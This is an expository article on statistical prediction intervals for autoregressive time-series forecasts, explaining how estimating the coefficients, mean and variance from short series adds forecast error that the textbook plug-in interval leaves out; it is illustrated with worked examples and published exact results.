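# Prediction intervals for autoregressive forecasts when the parameters are estimated

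## Autoregressive forecasts and the textbook interval

An autoregressive model forecasts a series from its own past values. For example, next quarter's economic growth might be a constant, plus a fraction of this quarter's growth, plus a smaller fraction of last quarter's, plus an unpredictable shock. Economists fit these models to output and unemployment, and engineers fit them to readings from industrial processes. Applying the fitted equation repeatedly gives a forecast for any future date.

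Forecasters attach a prediction interval to a forecast to show how far off it may be. The interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Textbooks give a simple formula for it that treats the coefficients estimated from the data as the true ones. Statisticians have worked for decades on how much error this assumption introduces in short series, and on how to avoid making it.

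### The model and its estimation

The simplest case is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1). For a series with mean zero it reads

yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where yₜ is the value at date t, φ is a fixed coefficient and εₜ is the innovation, the unpredictable shock that enters the series at that date. Innovations have mean zero and a constant variance σ², and each is independent of everything that came before it. Many books call εₜ the "error", but as Chatfield (1998) points out in *Prediction Intervals*, it is not an error in the ordinary sense of the word. If the series has a mean μ other than zero, the same equation holds for the deviations yₜ − μ.

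The coefficient φ determines how long an innovation affects the series. A shock of 1 today adds φ to the next value, φ² to the one after, and so on. With φ = 0.8, about a tenth of the shock remains after ten steps. If φ lies strictly between −1 and 1, the effect dies out and the series is stationary, meaning that it fluctuates around a fixed mean with a fixed variance, σ²/(1 − φ²). In the boundary case φ = 1, called a unit root, the effect is permanent and the AR(1) series is a random walk.

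An autoregression of order p, AR(p), uses the last p values instead of one:

yₜ = φ₁yₜ₋₁ + φ₂yₜ₋₂ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

The condition for stationarity is harder to see from the coefficients. Every root of the polynomial 1 − φ₁z − … − φₚzᵖ, real or complex, must be larger than 1 in absolute value. As before, this means that the effect of an innovation fades.

Forecasters have to get the coefficients from the data, and the usual method is least squares. It picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared one-step misses within the sample as small as possible. For the AR(1) with mean zero the answer is a ratio of two sums over the sample:

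φ̂ = Σ yₜ₋₁yₜ / Σ yₜ₋₁²

For higher orders, least squares is an ordinary regression of yₜ on its p previous values. The residuals, yₜ − φ̂yₜ₋₁ in the AR(1), estimate the unobserved innovations. The estimate s² of σ² is the average squared residual, usually with a small adjustment for the number of coefficients fitted. Maximum likelihood, the other common method, tends to give similar estimates in long series, but the two can differ noticeably when the series is short or close to a unit root.

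### Forecasting by iteration

Suppose first that the forecaster knows φ. The standard criterion for a forecast is the mean squared forecast error, the expected squared difference between the future value and its forecast. The forecast that minimises it is m, the expected value of the future observation given the data so far. For any forecast f, the expected squared error given those data is the variance of the future value around m, plus (f − m)². The variance does not depend on f, so the error is smallest when f = m.

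In the AR(1) the next value will be φyₙ + εₙ₊₁, where yₙ is the last observation. The innovation has expected value zero, so the forecast is φyₙ. Two steps ahead the equation calls for yₙ₊₁, which has not happened yet; the forecaster puts its forecast in its place and gets φ × φyₙ = φ²yₙ. Continuing in this way to horizon h, the number of steps ahead, gives

ŷₙ(h) = φʰyₙ

which shrinks towards the mean of zero as h grows. With more lags the recipe is the same. Run the equation forward, use observed values where they exist and forecasts where they do not, and set every future innovation to zero.

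Hansen (2012), in *Time Series and Forecasting, Lecture 3*, forecasts GDP growth using a fitted AR(2) with a constant: yₜ₊₁ = 1.6 + 0.30yₜ + 0.16yₜ₋₁. In the last two quarters, GDP grew at annual rates of 2.9 and then 1.8 percent. The first forecast is 1.6 + 0.30 × 1.8 + 0.16 × 2.9 = 2.6. The second treats that 2.6 as data: 1.6 + 0.30 × 2.6 + 0.16 × 1.8 = 2.7. Further forecasts rise gradually towards the equation's implied mean, 1.6/(1 − 0.30 − 0.16), or just under 3.

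The textbook interval applies to iterated multi-step forecasts. A forecaster can also regress the value h steps later directly on today's values, with a separate regression for each horizon. Hansen notes that these direct forecasts differ numerically from the iterated ones.

### The ψ weights and the error variance

Substituting the AR(1) equation into itself shows exactly what the forecast misses. Two steps ahead,

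yₙ₊₂ = φ²yₙ + φεₙ₊₁ + εₙ₊₂

and the first term on the right is the forecast, so the other two are the error. At horizon h the error is

yₙ₊ₕ − ŷₙ(h) = εₙ₊ₕ + φεₙ₊ₕ₋₁ + φ²εₙ₊ₕ₋₂ + … + φʰ⁻¹εₙ₊₁

When the parameters are known, the forecast error contains only innovations that arrive after the forecast date. The most recent innovation has its full effect, and the effects of earlier ones have partly faded by the target date.

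For an AR(p) the powers of φ give way to the ψ weights, the multipliers with which past innovations enter the current value. One can compute them by imagining a series at rest at zero, feeding in a single innovation of 1, and letting the equation run. The value j steps later is ψⱼ. So ψ₀ = 1, ψ₁ = φ₁, ψ₂ = φ₁ψ₁ + φ₂, and in general

ψⱼ = φ₁ψⱼ₋₁ + φ₂ψⱼ₋₂ + … + φₚψⱼ₋ₚ

with any weight of negative index equal to zero. Hansen's coefficients for GDP growth give 0.30, 0.25 and 0.12 for the first three steps, so in that model a surprise in growth has mostly gone within a year. In the AR(1), ψⱼ is simply φʲ.

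The weights can also be used to revise forecasts when a new observation comes in. If the next value is one unit above its forecast, the forecast for date n + h rises by ψₕ₋₁. Hitchcock, in *Prediction Limits*, gives this rule as a shortcut to avoid recomputing the forecast from scratch.

To find the variance of the forecast error, square the sum of weighted innovations and take its expected value. Because the innovations are independent with mean zero, all the cross-products average to zero. Each squared innovation contributes σ² times its squared weight, and the total is

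σ²(1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + … + ψ²ₕ₋₁)

One step ahead, this is σ². For the AR(1), the sum is a geometric series equal to σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²). It grows with the horizon but, in a stationary series, only up to σ²/(1 − φ²), the variance of the series. Far enough ahead, recent values carry no useful information, and the mean is just as good a forecast.

With a unit root, the standard deviation of the forecast error grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. Gu (2024), in *Forecasting*, tabulates an AR(2) that has a unit root, with coefficients 1.8 and −0.8. In units of σ, its forecast error has a standard deviation of 1 at the first step, 2.06 at the second, 4.35 at the fourth and 6.62 at the sixth. For Hansen's GDP equation, the standard deviation at four steps is only about 1.08. Two models with the same σ can therefore have very different intervals because their coefficients differ.

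### The plug-in interval

Suppose also that the innovations are normally distributed. The forecast error is a weighted sum of them, so it is also normal, with mean zero and the variance just derived. A normal variable falls within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, and within 1.96 95% of the time. A forecaster who knew φ and σ would therefore have an exact interval, the forecast plus or minus the right multiple of the forecast error's standard deviation.

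Nobody knows φ and σ, and the usual practice is to put the estimates where the true values should go:

ŷₙ(h) ± z · s · √(1 + ψ̂₁² + ψ̂₂² + … + ψ̂²ₕ₋₁)

Here z is the normal multiple, 1.645 for a 90% interval, and both the forecast and the weights ψ̂ⱼ come from the estimated coefficients. In *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997) call this the plug-in interval and describe the method as equivalent to assuming that the ψ weights are known. ARIMA models are a wider family that includes autoregressions.

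The 90% attached to such an interval is its nominal level, the stated probability that it contains the future value. Its coverage is the actual probability that it does. The two are equal when the parameters are known and the innovations are normal, but they need not be when the parameters are estimated. Weisstein's entry *Prediction Interval* states the strict requirement that limits computed from the data must contain the future observation with at least the nominal probability, whatever the true parameter values. By that standard, the plug-in interval is an approximate prediction interval.

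The nominal level also applies to one horizon at a time. If a forecaster draws a 95% interval for each of the next twelve months, the chance that at least one value falls outside its interval is much larger than 5%, as Chatfield warns. Joint statements about all twelve months need other techniques.

Some books call the prediction interval a confidence interval, which invites confusion. A confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the coefficient φ or the mean of the future value given the data, whereas a prediction interval is for the future value itself, which is still random at the time of the forecast. As the sample grows, a confidence interval for φ shrinks towards a single point, while a prediction interval for the next value settles at a width set by the innovations. *A Projection-Based ARIMA Framework for Nonlinear Dynamics in Macroeconomic and Financial Time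 Series* (2025) constructs both from the same simulations. The spread of the re-estimated means gives the confidence interval, and adding a randomly drawn innovation to each of those means gives the prediction interval.

Textbooks acknowledge that the plug-in formula treats estimated parameters as known. In their chapter *Forecasting*, Cryer and Chan mostly assume that the model is known exactly, including its parameter values. They concede that this is never true in practice, but argue that estimation makes little difference in large samples. Box, Jenkins and Reinsel take the same approach in the chapter *Forecasting* of *Time Series Analysis*, with an exception for models fitted to few data points. Chatfield suggests that the effect of estimation on coverage could be non-trivial below about 50 observations, especially at long horizons and in models with many parameters. He still considers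 the plug-in interval adequate for most purposes, given everything else that can go wrong with a forecast.

Many real series are shorter than that, including Cryer and Chan's example, which has 35 observations of a colour property of an industrial product. Maximum likelihood gives a mean of 74.33, an innovation variance of 24.8 and a coefficient of 0.5705 (standard error 0.1435). If we treat these estimates as true and start from a last value of 67, the one-step forecast is 74.33 + 0.5705 × (67 − 74.33), or 70.15. Hitchcock's 95% plug-in intervals are 60.39 to 79.91 at one step, 60.71 to 83.18 at two steps and 62.41 to 86.20 at ten. By the tenth step, the forecast is almost back at the mean and the interval has almost stopped widening.

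### A worked series

In a simpler, hypothetical example, a series has n = 30 observations and a mean known to be zero. An AR(1) model fitted by least squares has an estimated coefficient of 0.8 and s = 1, and the last observed value is 2. The 90% plug-in intervals for the next four values are as follows.

| Horizon h | Forecast | Standard deviation of the error | 90% plug-in interval |
|---|---|---|---|
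| 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 ± 1.645 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 ± 2.11 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.43 | 1.02 ± 2.36 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.82 ± 2.50 |

At h = 4 the ψ weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. Their squares add up to 2.31, whose square root is 1.52. Multiplying that by 1.645 gives a half-width of 2.50, so the interval runs from about −1.68 to 3.32. At very long horizons the interval would settle at 0 ± 2.74.

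A popular shortcut multiplies the one-step variance by h to get the variance at step h. Chatfield advises against it because it holds only for a random walk. Here it would give a variance of 4 instead of 2.31 at the fourth step, making the interval nearly a third too wide.

These calculations do not use the sample size, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from estimating the parameters. If the same 0.8 and the same s had come from 30,000 observations instead of 30, the table would be identical, even though the forecaster would have far better grounds for believing the 0.8.

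## The two parts of the forecast error and their sizes

An estimate of 0.8 from 30 observations could easily have come from a series whose true coefficient is 0.7 or 0.9. If the last value is 2, coefficients of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give one-step forecasts of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, and four-step forecasts of 0.48, 0.82 and 1.31. These differences are unrelated to future shocks, and the plug-in interval does not account for them. How much they matter depends on the sample size, the horizon, the persistence of the series and whether the forecaster must also estimate the mean.

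### Splitting the error

Someone who knew φ would forecast φʰyₙ. A forecaster who has only an estimate uses φ̂ʰyₙ. The error of this second forecast is

yₙ₊ₕ − φ̂ʰyₙ = (yₙ₊ₕ − φʰyₙ) + (φʰ − φ̂ʰ)yₙ

The difference yₙ₊ₕ − φʰyₙ is the innovation part, the weighted sum of future innovations that gives the plug-in interval its width. The rest of the error, (φʰ − φ̂ʰ)yₙ, is the estimation part, which is the forecast with the true coefficient minus the forecast with the estimated one. The same split works for any number of lags, and Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (1999), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, write it out for an AR(p) with a constant. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2012), in *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes*, call the innovation part the "characteristic error" and the two parts together the "total error". They also mention the error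 from selecting the wrong model, but leave it out of their calculations.

Squaring the sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product, and the product has mean zero. The innovation part contains only εₙ₊₁ to εₙ₊ₕ, while the estimation part depends on φ, φ̂ and yₙ, which are all fixed by date n. Future innovations are independent of everything up to date n, so the expected product equals the product of the two parts' means, and the innovation part has mean zero. This holds even though φ̂ and yₙ come from the same series, and even if φ̂ is biased. It does require the model to be correct, because if the equation omits a lag, past values partly predict its errors.

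The mean squared forecast error is therefore a plain sum:

E(yₙ₊ₕ − φ̂ʰyₙ)² = σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²) + E[(φ̂ʰ − φʰ)²yₙ²]

Estimating φ can only increase the variance of the forecast error. The interval widens less than it would if the standard deviations of the two parts added, because their variances add instead. If the estimation part has a mean square one tenth as large as the innovation variance, the standard deviation of the whole error rises by only about 5%.

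### From an error in φ̂ to an error in the forecast

One step ahead, the estimation part is just (φ − φ̂)yₙ. Further ahead the coefficient enters as a power, and the usual approach is to replace the curve φʰ by its tangent. The derivative of φʰ is hφʰ⁻¹, so for a small error in the estimate

φ̂ʰ − φʰ ≈ hφʰ⁻¹(φ̂ − φ)

Squaring this, multiplying by yₙ² and averaging over the possible values of φ̂ gives a mean square of roughly

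h²φ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ · yₙ² · var(φ̂)

This holds yₙ at its observed value, which is one of two possible conventions. In a stationary AR(1), the variance of the least squares estimate of φ is about (1 − φ²)/n. It doesn't depend on σ², because larger innovations also spread out the lagged values used in the regression. In short series, least squares also tends to underestimate φ, so the variance doesn't capture all of the estimation error.

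In the worked series, n = 30, φ̂ = 0.8, s = 1 and the last value is 2. The variance of φ̂ is about 0.36/30 = 0.012, so its standard error is about 0.11. At one step, the estimation variance is 0.012 × yₙ² = 0.048, compared with an innovation variance of 1. At four steps, the multiplier h²φ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ is 16 × 0.262 = 4.19, which raises the estimation variance to 0.20, compared with an innovation variance of 2.31. At ten steps, the estimation variance falls to 0.09, while the innovation variance rises to 2.75.

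The estimation variance rises and then falls because h grows with each step while φʰ⁻¹ shrinks. Iterating the equation uses φ̂ once per step, so the same estimation error enters the forecast h times. Meanwhile, the forecast shrinks towards the mean. By step 30, coefficients of 0.7 and 0.8 both give a forecast of practically zero, so it matters little which is right. The product hφʰ⁻¹ grows as long as h is below φ/(1 − φ). For φ = 0.8 that ratio is 4, and the estimation variance is largest at steps four and five. For φ = 0.9 it peaks at steps nine and ten, and for any positive φ below 0.5 it peaks at the first step.

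Because the estimation part contains the factor yₙ², the error in φ̂ matters a great deal when the last observation is unusually far from the mean. If the last observation equals the mean, every coefficient gives the same forecast and the estimation part is zero.

The tangent approximation works well at four steps but is rough at ten, because φ¹⁰ curves sharply upwards in this range. Moving the coefficient from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the ten-step forecast by 0.48, while moving it to 0.7 lowers it by only 0.16. The tangent gives a change of 0.27 in both directions. The average of the two squared changes is 0.13, compared with 0.07 from the tangent. The estimate of 0.09 for the estimation variance at ten steps is therefore probably too low, though the correct value would still be small next to the variance of 2.75 from future shocks.

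A forecaster who wants a figure for the model in general, and not for one particular last value, can replace yₙ² by its average, σ²/(1 − φ²). The factors 1 − φ² cancel and leave

h²φ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾σ²/n

which at one step is simply σ²/n. In the worked series this gives 0.03, 0.14 and 0.06 at one, four and ten steps. The earlier figures were higher because a last value of 2 is somewhat further out than usual: its square is 4, and the average square is 2.78.

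This averaging treats φ̂ and yₙ as independent, but yₙ belongs to the sample that produced φ̂. Grigoryeva and Ortega avoid the difficulty by assuming that the forecaster estimates the model on one series and forecasts a separate one. In practice, forecasters use the same series for both, but Grigoryeva and Ortega point out that many results obtained under the assumption remain valid in that case. Among the papers they cite for this is Samaranayake and Hasza's *Properties of Predictors for Multivariate Autoregressive Models with Estimated Parameters* (1988), which derives the mean squared error up to terms in 1/n when the same series is used for both, with several variables at once.

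### More lags

In an AR(p), an error in any one coefficient enters the forecast at every step. Suppose the estimate of φᵢ is too high by a small amount δ. At each future date, the fitted equation then adds δ times the value i dates earlier, and this mistake passes forward with the ψ weights just as an innovation would. By horizon h the forecast is off by about δ times

ψ₀ŷₙ(h − i) + ψ₁ŷₙ(h − 1 − i) + … + ψₕ₋₁ŷₙ(1 − i)

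where the "forecast" for a date no later than n is the observed value. In the AR(1) each of the h terms equals φʰ⁻¹yₙ, and the sum is the familiar hφʰ⁻¹yₙ.

Let g be the vector of these p sums, one for each coefficient, and V the covariance matrix of the coefficient estimates. The mean square of the estimation part is then about g′Vg. This is an example of the delta method, which combines the rates at which a quantity changes with each parameter with the variances and covariances of the estimates. Grigoryeva and Ortega credit the forecasting version to Lütkepohl and show that one can compute it without simulation for a wider class of linear models.

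Averaging over the last p observations gives an expression that contains only the parameters of the model. Ing (2004), in *Selecting Optimal Multistep Predictors for Autoregressive Processes of Unknown Order*, states it for a stationary AR(p) with no constant, fitted by least squares to the same series that it forecasts:

(σ²/n) · tr(Γ Lₕ Γ⁻¹ Lₕ′), with Lₕ = ψ₀Aʰ⁻¹ + ψ₁Aʰ⁻² + … + ψₕ₋₁I

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal elements, and Γ is the covariance matrix of p consecutive values of the series. The p × p matrix A has φ₁ to φₚ in its first column, ones just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When p = 1, every quantity is a single number, Lₕ is hφʰ⁻¹, and the formula reduces to the AR(1) result.

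One step ahead, L₁ is the identity matrix and the expression reduces to pσ²/n. Each estimated coefficient therefore adds σ²/n to the forecast error variance, even if its true value is zero. An AR(4) fitted to a series that is really an AR(1) has four times the one-step estimation variance of an AR(1) fitted to the same series. With 30 observations, estimation error adds 13% to the innovation variance for the AR(4) and 3% for the AR(1).

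At two steps the expression becomes (σ²/n)[(p + 2)φ₁² + p − 1 + φₚ²]. In Hansen's equation for GDP growth, where the coefficients are 0.30 and 0.16, this is 1.39σ²/n, down from 2σ²/n at one step. In an AR(1) with φ = 0.8 it is 2.56σ²/n, up from σ²/n at one step. The error in the coefficients therefore matters most at the shortest horizon when the series has little persistence, and at a longer horizon when the series is persistent.

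These figures are for iterated forecasts. The direct method, which runs a separate regression for each horizon, usually has a larger estimation part if the model includes all the lags it needs. In the AR(1) with φ = 0.8, the direct method's two-step estimation part is 2.92σ²/n. One exception is Ing's AR(2) with φ₁ = 0, where the two-step forecast depends only on yₙ. A direct regression on that one value has an estimation part of σ²/n, while iterating the two-lag model gives (1 + φ₂²)σ²/n.

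Ing's simulations can also be used to check the algebra. They cover four AR(2) models chosen so that the three-step forecast needs only the last value, with 20,000 series per case. Ing compared the estimation part of the error in a one-lag direct forecast with that in the iterated two-lag forecast. With coefficients 0.9 and −0.81, the theoretical ratio of direct to iterated is 0.667 in very long series, and the simulated ratio was 0.700 with 150 observations. With coefficients 0.5 and −0.25, the theoretical ratio is 1.76 and the simulated ratio was 1.72. However, 150 observations is a comfortable sample size in this subject, and 20 or fewer would be a harder test of the approximation.

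### When the mean is unknown too

The discussion so far has assumed a known mean of zero. In practice the mean must also be estimated, and at long horizons this adds more to the forecast error than estimating the autoregressive coefficient does.

An AR(1) with mean μ can also take the form yₜ = α + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, with the intercept α equal to μ(1 − φ). Suppose for a moment that the forecaster knows φ and has to estimate only α. Each difference yₜ − φyₜ₋₁ equals α plus an innovation, so the average of n such differences estimates α with variance σ²/n. An error of δ in the intercept puts the first forecast off by δ. The second is off by δ again, plus φ times the error already in the first, and so on:

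δ(1 + φ + φ² + … + φʰ⁻¹) = δ(1 − φʰ)/(1 − φ)

The contribution to the mean squared error is therefore

(σ²/n) · ((1 − φʰ)/(1 − φ))²

When φ is also unknown, it's easier to work with μ̂ and φ̂. Their errors are uncorrelated in large samples, so the contributions of the mean and the coefficient add. For the worked series, if the estimated mean is zero and the other numbers are unchanged, the variances are as follows.

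| Horizon h | Innovation part | Due to the coefficient | Due to the mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 3.50 |
| 20 | 2.78 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 3.60 |

Some totals differ from the sums because of rounding. From the third step on, estimating the mean contributes more to the error than estimating the coefficient, and the mean's contribution never falls, unlike the coefficient's. A long-range forecast from a stationary model is close to the estimated mean, so it includes the full error of that estimate. The mean's contribution therefore levels off at the variance of μ̂, σ²/(n(1 − φ)²), which is 0.83 here.

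That is a large number for 30 observations. The average of 30 independent draws with the same variance of 2.78 would have a variance of only 0.09. The difference is due to persistence. When φ = 0.8, a series that is above its mean tends to stay there for a while, so neighbouring observations give largely the same information about the mean. For estimating the mean, 30 of them are worth about as much as three or four independent ones.

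The estimation part is 8% of the innovation variance at one step, 21% at four and 27% at ten. This makes the standard deviation of the whole error about 4%, 10% and 13% larger, respectively, than the one in the plug-in formula. With 300 observations and the same estimates, the estimation part would add about 2% to the variance at four steps, and with 30,000 it would add a negligible amount. Grigoryeva and Ortega describe the estimation part as usually small for a single series with a sizeable sample, but they expect it to be the main source of error in many models with several variables, which have far more coefficients.

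### The order-1/n formula and the exact errors

Averaging over the last value and adding the three contributions gives the mean squared forecast error of an AR(1) with an estimated intercept, up to terms in 1/n:

σ²[(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²) + (1/n){h²φ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ + ((1 − φʰ)/(1 − φ))²}]

The mean squared forecast error at one step is approximately σ²(1 + 2/n), whatever the value of φ. The formula goes back to Fuller and Hasza (1981). It omits terms that shrink faster than 1/n, and its derivation doesn't guarantee that they are negligible when n is 20.

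Magnus and Pesaran (1989), in *The Exact Multi-period Mean-square Forecast Error*, calculated the true mean squared forecast error for normal innovations. The least squares estimate φ̂ is a ratio of two quadratic expressions in the data. They used the moments of such ratios to derive an exact expression for the mean squared error, then evaluated it by numerical integration. They covered samples of 10, 15 and 20 observations, horizons of up to four steps and coefficients from −0.99 to 0.99. The table below compares some of their results for stationary series with the formula, with σ² = 1.

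| n | φ | h | Innovation part alone | Order-1/n formula | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 4 | 2.31 | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 4 | 3.00 | 4.01 | 4.12 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 4 | 3.88 | 5.41 | 5.15 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3 | 2.05 | 3.01 | 3.62 |

When φ = 0.9, estimation raises the true error by more than a third, from 3.00 to 4.12. The formula accounts for nine tenths of this increase, which is good for such a crude approximation. With only 10 observations (the last row), it accounts for about 60% of the increase due to estimation, but is still much closer to the true error than the innovation part alone.

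The formula is inaccurate in a different way near a unit root. With 20 observations and φ = 0.99, it is too high at four steps. At one step, the exact error with n = 20 rises from 1.11 at φ = 0 to 1.17 at φ = 0.9 and then falls to 1.16 at φ = 0.99, while the formula gives 1.10 throughout. Magnus and Pesaran judged the formula's agreement with their exact results quite good outside this region.

The results for negative coefficients confirm how the mean enters. The innovation part and the coefficient's contribution do not depend on the sign of φ, yet with n = 20 and h = 4 the exact error is 4.12 at φ = 0.9 and 3.56 at φ = −0.9. When φ is negative, an error in the intercept changes sign at each step and mostly cancels, so the last term of the formula is close to zero. At φ = −0.9 the formula gives a total of 3.42.

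Exact values can also be used to check simulations. Fuller and Hasza had earlier estimated some of the same errors by averaging over artificial series. For n = 10 and φ = 0.99, their estimates were 1.31, 2.70 and 4.46 at one, two and three steps, while the exact values are 1.34, 2.82 and 4.89. Magnus and Pesaran attribute the low estimates to using the same number of artificial series for every φ, although many more are needed when φ is near 1.

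The exact values quoted so far assume that the series was already fluctuating around its mean when the sample began. If it was not, the error can be much larger. In one of Magnus and Pesaran's variants, the intercept equals one standard deviation of the innovations, and the first observation has that same expected value. With φ = 0.99, the long-run mean is 100, and the series rises towards it from 1 throughout the sample. The four-step error with n = 20 is 8.03 instead of 5.15. With φ = 0.9, where the mean is 10, it is 4.68 instead of 4.12. Least squares forecasts are biased for such a series but unbiased in the stationary case. The starting level hardly matters when φ is negative.

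### Errors that shrink with the horizon, or have no mean square

When φ is close to zero, the mean squared forecast error can fall as the horizon lengthens. With n = 20 and φ = 0, Magnus and Pesaran give values of 1.113, 1.062, 1.056 and 1.054 for the first four steps. They had found the same pattern a year earlier, in work with Hoque on the model without an intercept, and called it counterintuitive.

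The decomposition helps explain why the forecast error can fall as the horizon grows. When φ = 0, the series is pure noise around its mean, and the innovation part is 1 at every horizon. But the forecaster has to estimate φ, and with 20 observations the estimate is typically off by about 0.2. An estimate of 0.2 multiplies the last observation's deviation from the mean by 0.2 in the one-step forecast, by 0.04 in the two-step forecast, and by almost zero in the four-step forecast. What remains is the error in estimating the mean, which contributes about 1/20 at every horizon. With only 10 observations, however, the error near φ = 0 falls from the first step to the second and then rises slightly at the third.

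The same can happen in persistent series, but later. In the worked series with a known mean of zero, the innovation variance has almost stopped growing by the eighth or ninth step, while the coefficient's contribution is shrinking. Under the linear approximation, their sum peaks at 2.84 at the ninth step and then falls towards 2.78. If the mean is also estimated, its growing contribution outweighs the decline and the total keeps rising, as in the table above.

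Ericsson and Marquez (1989), in *Exact and Approximate Multi-Period Mean-Square Forecast Errors For Dynamic Econometric Models*, argue that such peaks matter in practice. They compared an easily computed approximation, due to Schmidt and Baillie, with exact and simulated errors for the AR(1). The approximation was accurate and helped to explain why the error can fall as the horizon grows. They report that, for the dynamics typical of econometric models, the mean squared error often peaks between one and twelve periods ahead, the horizons that interest forecasters and policy makers. A plug-in interval can't reproduce this peak, because its width never decreases with the horizon.

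Magnus and Pesaran also found, surprisingly, that with n observations the mean squared error is finite only for horizons up to (n − 3)/2 and infinite beyond that. The last finite horizon is the eighth with 20 observations and the thirteenth with 30. Without an intercept, the limit is (n − 2)/2.

The average squared forecast can be infinite because the denominator of φ̂, which measures the spread of the lagged values, can be close to zero. Very rarely, the first n − 1 values in a sample are almost identical and the last one is not. The regression then fits a line through points whose lagged values are nearly equal, and the slope can be enormous. The probability that the spread is below some small number d is proportional to dⁿ⁻², while φ̂ can be as large as 1/d. The squared forecast contains φ̂ to the power 2h, so its average is finite only if the probability shrinks fast enough to offset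 the growth of that power, which requires 2h to be less than n − 2.

This has little practical importance. The table for the worked series lists a total variance of 3.60 at the twentieth step, where the true mean squared error is infinite. The 3.60 is still more useful because it describes the errors that occur in ordinary samples, while the infinity comes from samples so improbable that no forecaster will ever meet one. Rejecting estimates of φ outside the range from −1 to 1 would make the mean squared error finite at every horizon. An interval's coverage is a probability, so it exists even when the mean squared error is infinite. Ericsson and Marquez (1998), in *A Framework for Economic Forecasting*, returned to both phenomena, called them "seemingly puzzling", and attributed the puzzlement to studying such properties in isolation from the rest of the forecasting process.

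### Error in the innovation variance

A forecaster also has to estimate σ², but that estimate doesn't appear in the estimation part of the error because the point forecast depends only on the estimated coefficients, as the equations of Pascual and colleagues show. The forecaster uses the estimated variance only to put an interval around the forecast. Doubling s would not change any forecast in the worked series, or the mean squared forecast error, but it would make the interval twice as wide.

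The error in s is sizeable in short series. With normal innovations, its standard deviation is roughly σ/√(2n), which is 13% of σ for n = 30. When σ = 1, the half-width of a 90% plug-in interval at one step would be 1.645 if the forecaster knew σ, but with s in its place it could easily be anywhere from about 1.43 to 1.86. Comparisons of mean squared errors do not show this variation.

Errors in the coefficients affect both the position and the width of the interval, because the plug-in formula also uses the estimated coefficients to compute the ψ weights. In the worked series, φ̂ = 0.8 gives a four-step forecast of 0.82 with a standard deviation of 1.52. With φ̂ = 0.7, the forecast would have been 0.48 and the standard deviation 1.36. With φ̂ = 0.9, they would have been 1.31 and 1.73. An estimate that is too low therefore pulls the forecast too close to the mean and makes the interval too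 narrow.

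## Which repetitions the coverage probability refers to

The variance of φ̂ in the worked series is about 0.012. A variance describes how much a quantity changes from one repetition to the next, but the forecaster has only one series and one estimate, 0.8. A frequentist therefore has to say which imaginary repetitions the variance refers to. Statisticians have used a separate copy of the series, fresh draws of the whole series, and fresh draws that all end in the observed values. The choice can change the width of the interval considerably when the series ends far from its mean.

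### Coverage given all the data

If the forecaster holds all 30 observations fixed, the estimate φ̂ = 0.8 and the last value yₙ = 2 are constants. The estimation part of the error, (φ − φ̂)yₙ, is then an unknown constant, and only the future innovation is random. If the true coefficient is 0.7 and σ = 1, the next value is normal with mean 1.4 and variance 1, and the 90% plug-in interval, 1.60 ± 1.645, contains it with probability 89.3%. If the true coefficient is 0.5 instead, the probability is 84.0%.

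Forecasters would most like to know this probability for their own interval. They can't compute it without knowing φ, but they can study how it behaves over repeated samples. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) distinguishes conditional coverage, which is the probability given the observed data, from unconditional coverage, which is its average over all the data sets that could have occurred. Conditional coverage is a random variable because it depends on the data, while unconditional coverage is a fixed property of the method and so is convenient for comparing methods. In work on autoregressions, "conditional" often means given only the last p values, so it helps to check what an author holds fixed.

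An interval can have exactly the right coverage on average and still fall short in many samples. Zhang and Politis (2020), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, illustrate this with a linear regression that has normal errors of known variance. The standard interval allows for estimation error, and its unconditional coverage is exactly the nominal level. Given all the data, however, its coverage reaches that level in only about 68% of samples. The interval is slightly too wide when the estimated mean is right, and its coverage falls as the estimate moves away from the truth. Coverage drops to the nominal level when the estimate is one standard error off, and a normal estimate lies within one standard error of the truth 68% of the time. By their formula, a forecaster who wants at least nominal coverage in 95% of samples must add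 nearly four times as much width for estimation error as the standard interval does.

### Forecasting an independent copy

The mathematics is simplest when, as Grigoryeva and Ortega assume, one series is used for estimation and another for forecasting. The two series are independent but have the same statistical properties, so fixing the values of the series to be forecast does not change the sampling distribution of φ̂.

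Akaike (1969), in *Fitting Autoregressive Models for Prediction*, built a criterion for choosing the number of lags on this idea. His final prediction error is the expected squared one-step error when a forecaster applies the model fitted to one series to another independent realisation of the same process. For an autoregression of order p with a constant, it is approximately

σ²(1 + (p + 1)/n)

provided that the model includes all the lags it needs. With p = 1 this is σ²(1 + 2/n), the same as the order-1/n formula at one step. Akaike estimated the final prediction error for each order up to a maximum and adopted the order with the smallest estimate. For one real series of 511 observations he arrived at order 15. By the formula, estimating the 16 parameters of that model adds about 3% to the innovation variance.

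Bhansali (1978), in *Linear Prediction by Autoregressive Model Fitting in the Time Domain*, used the same two-series arrangement to find how much estimating the coefficients adds to the prediction error when the number of lags grows with the sample size.

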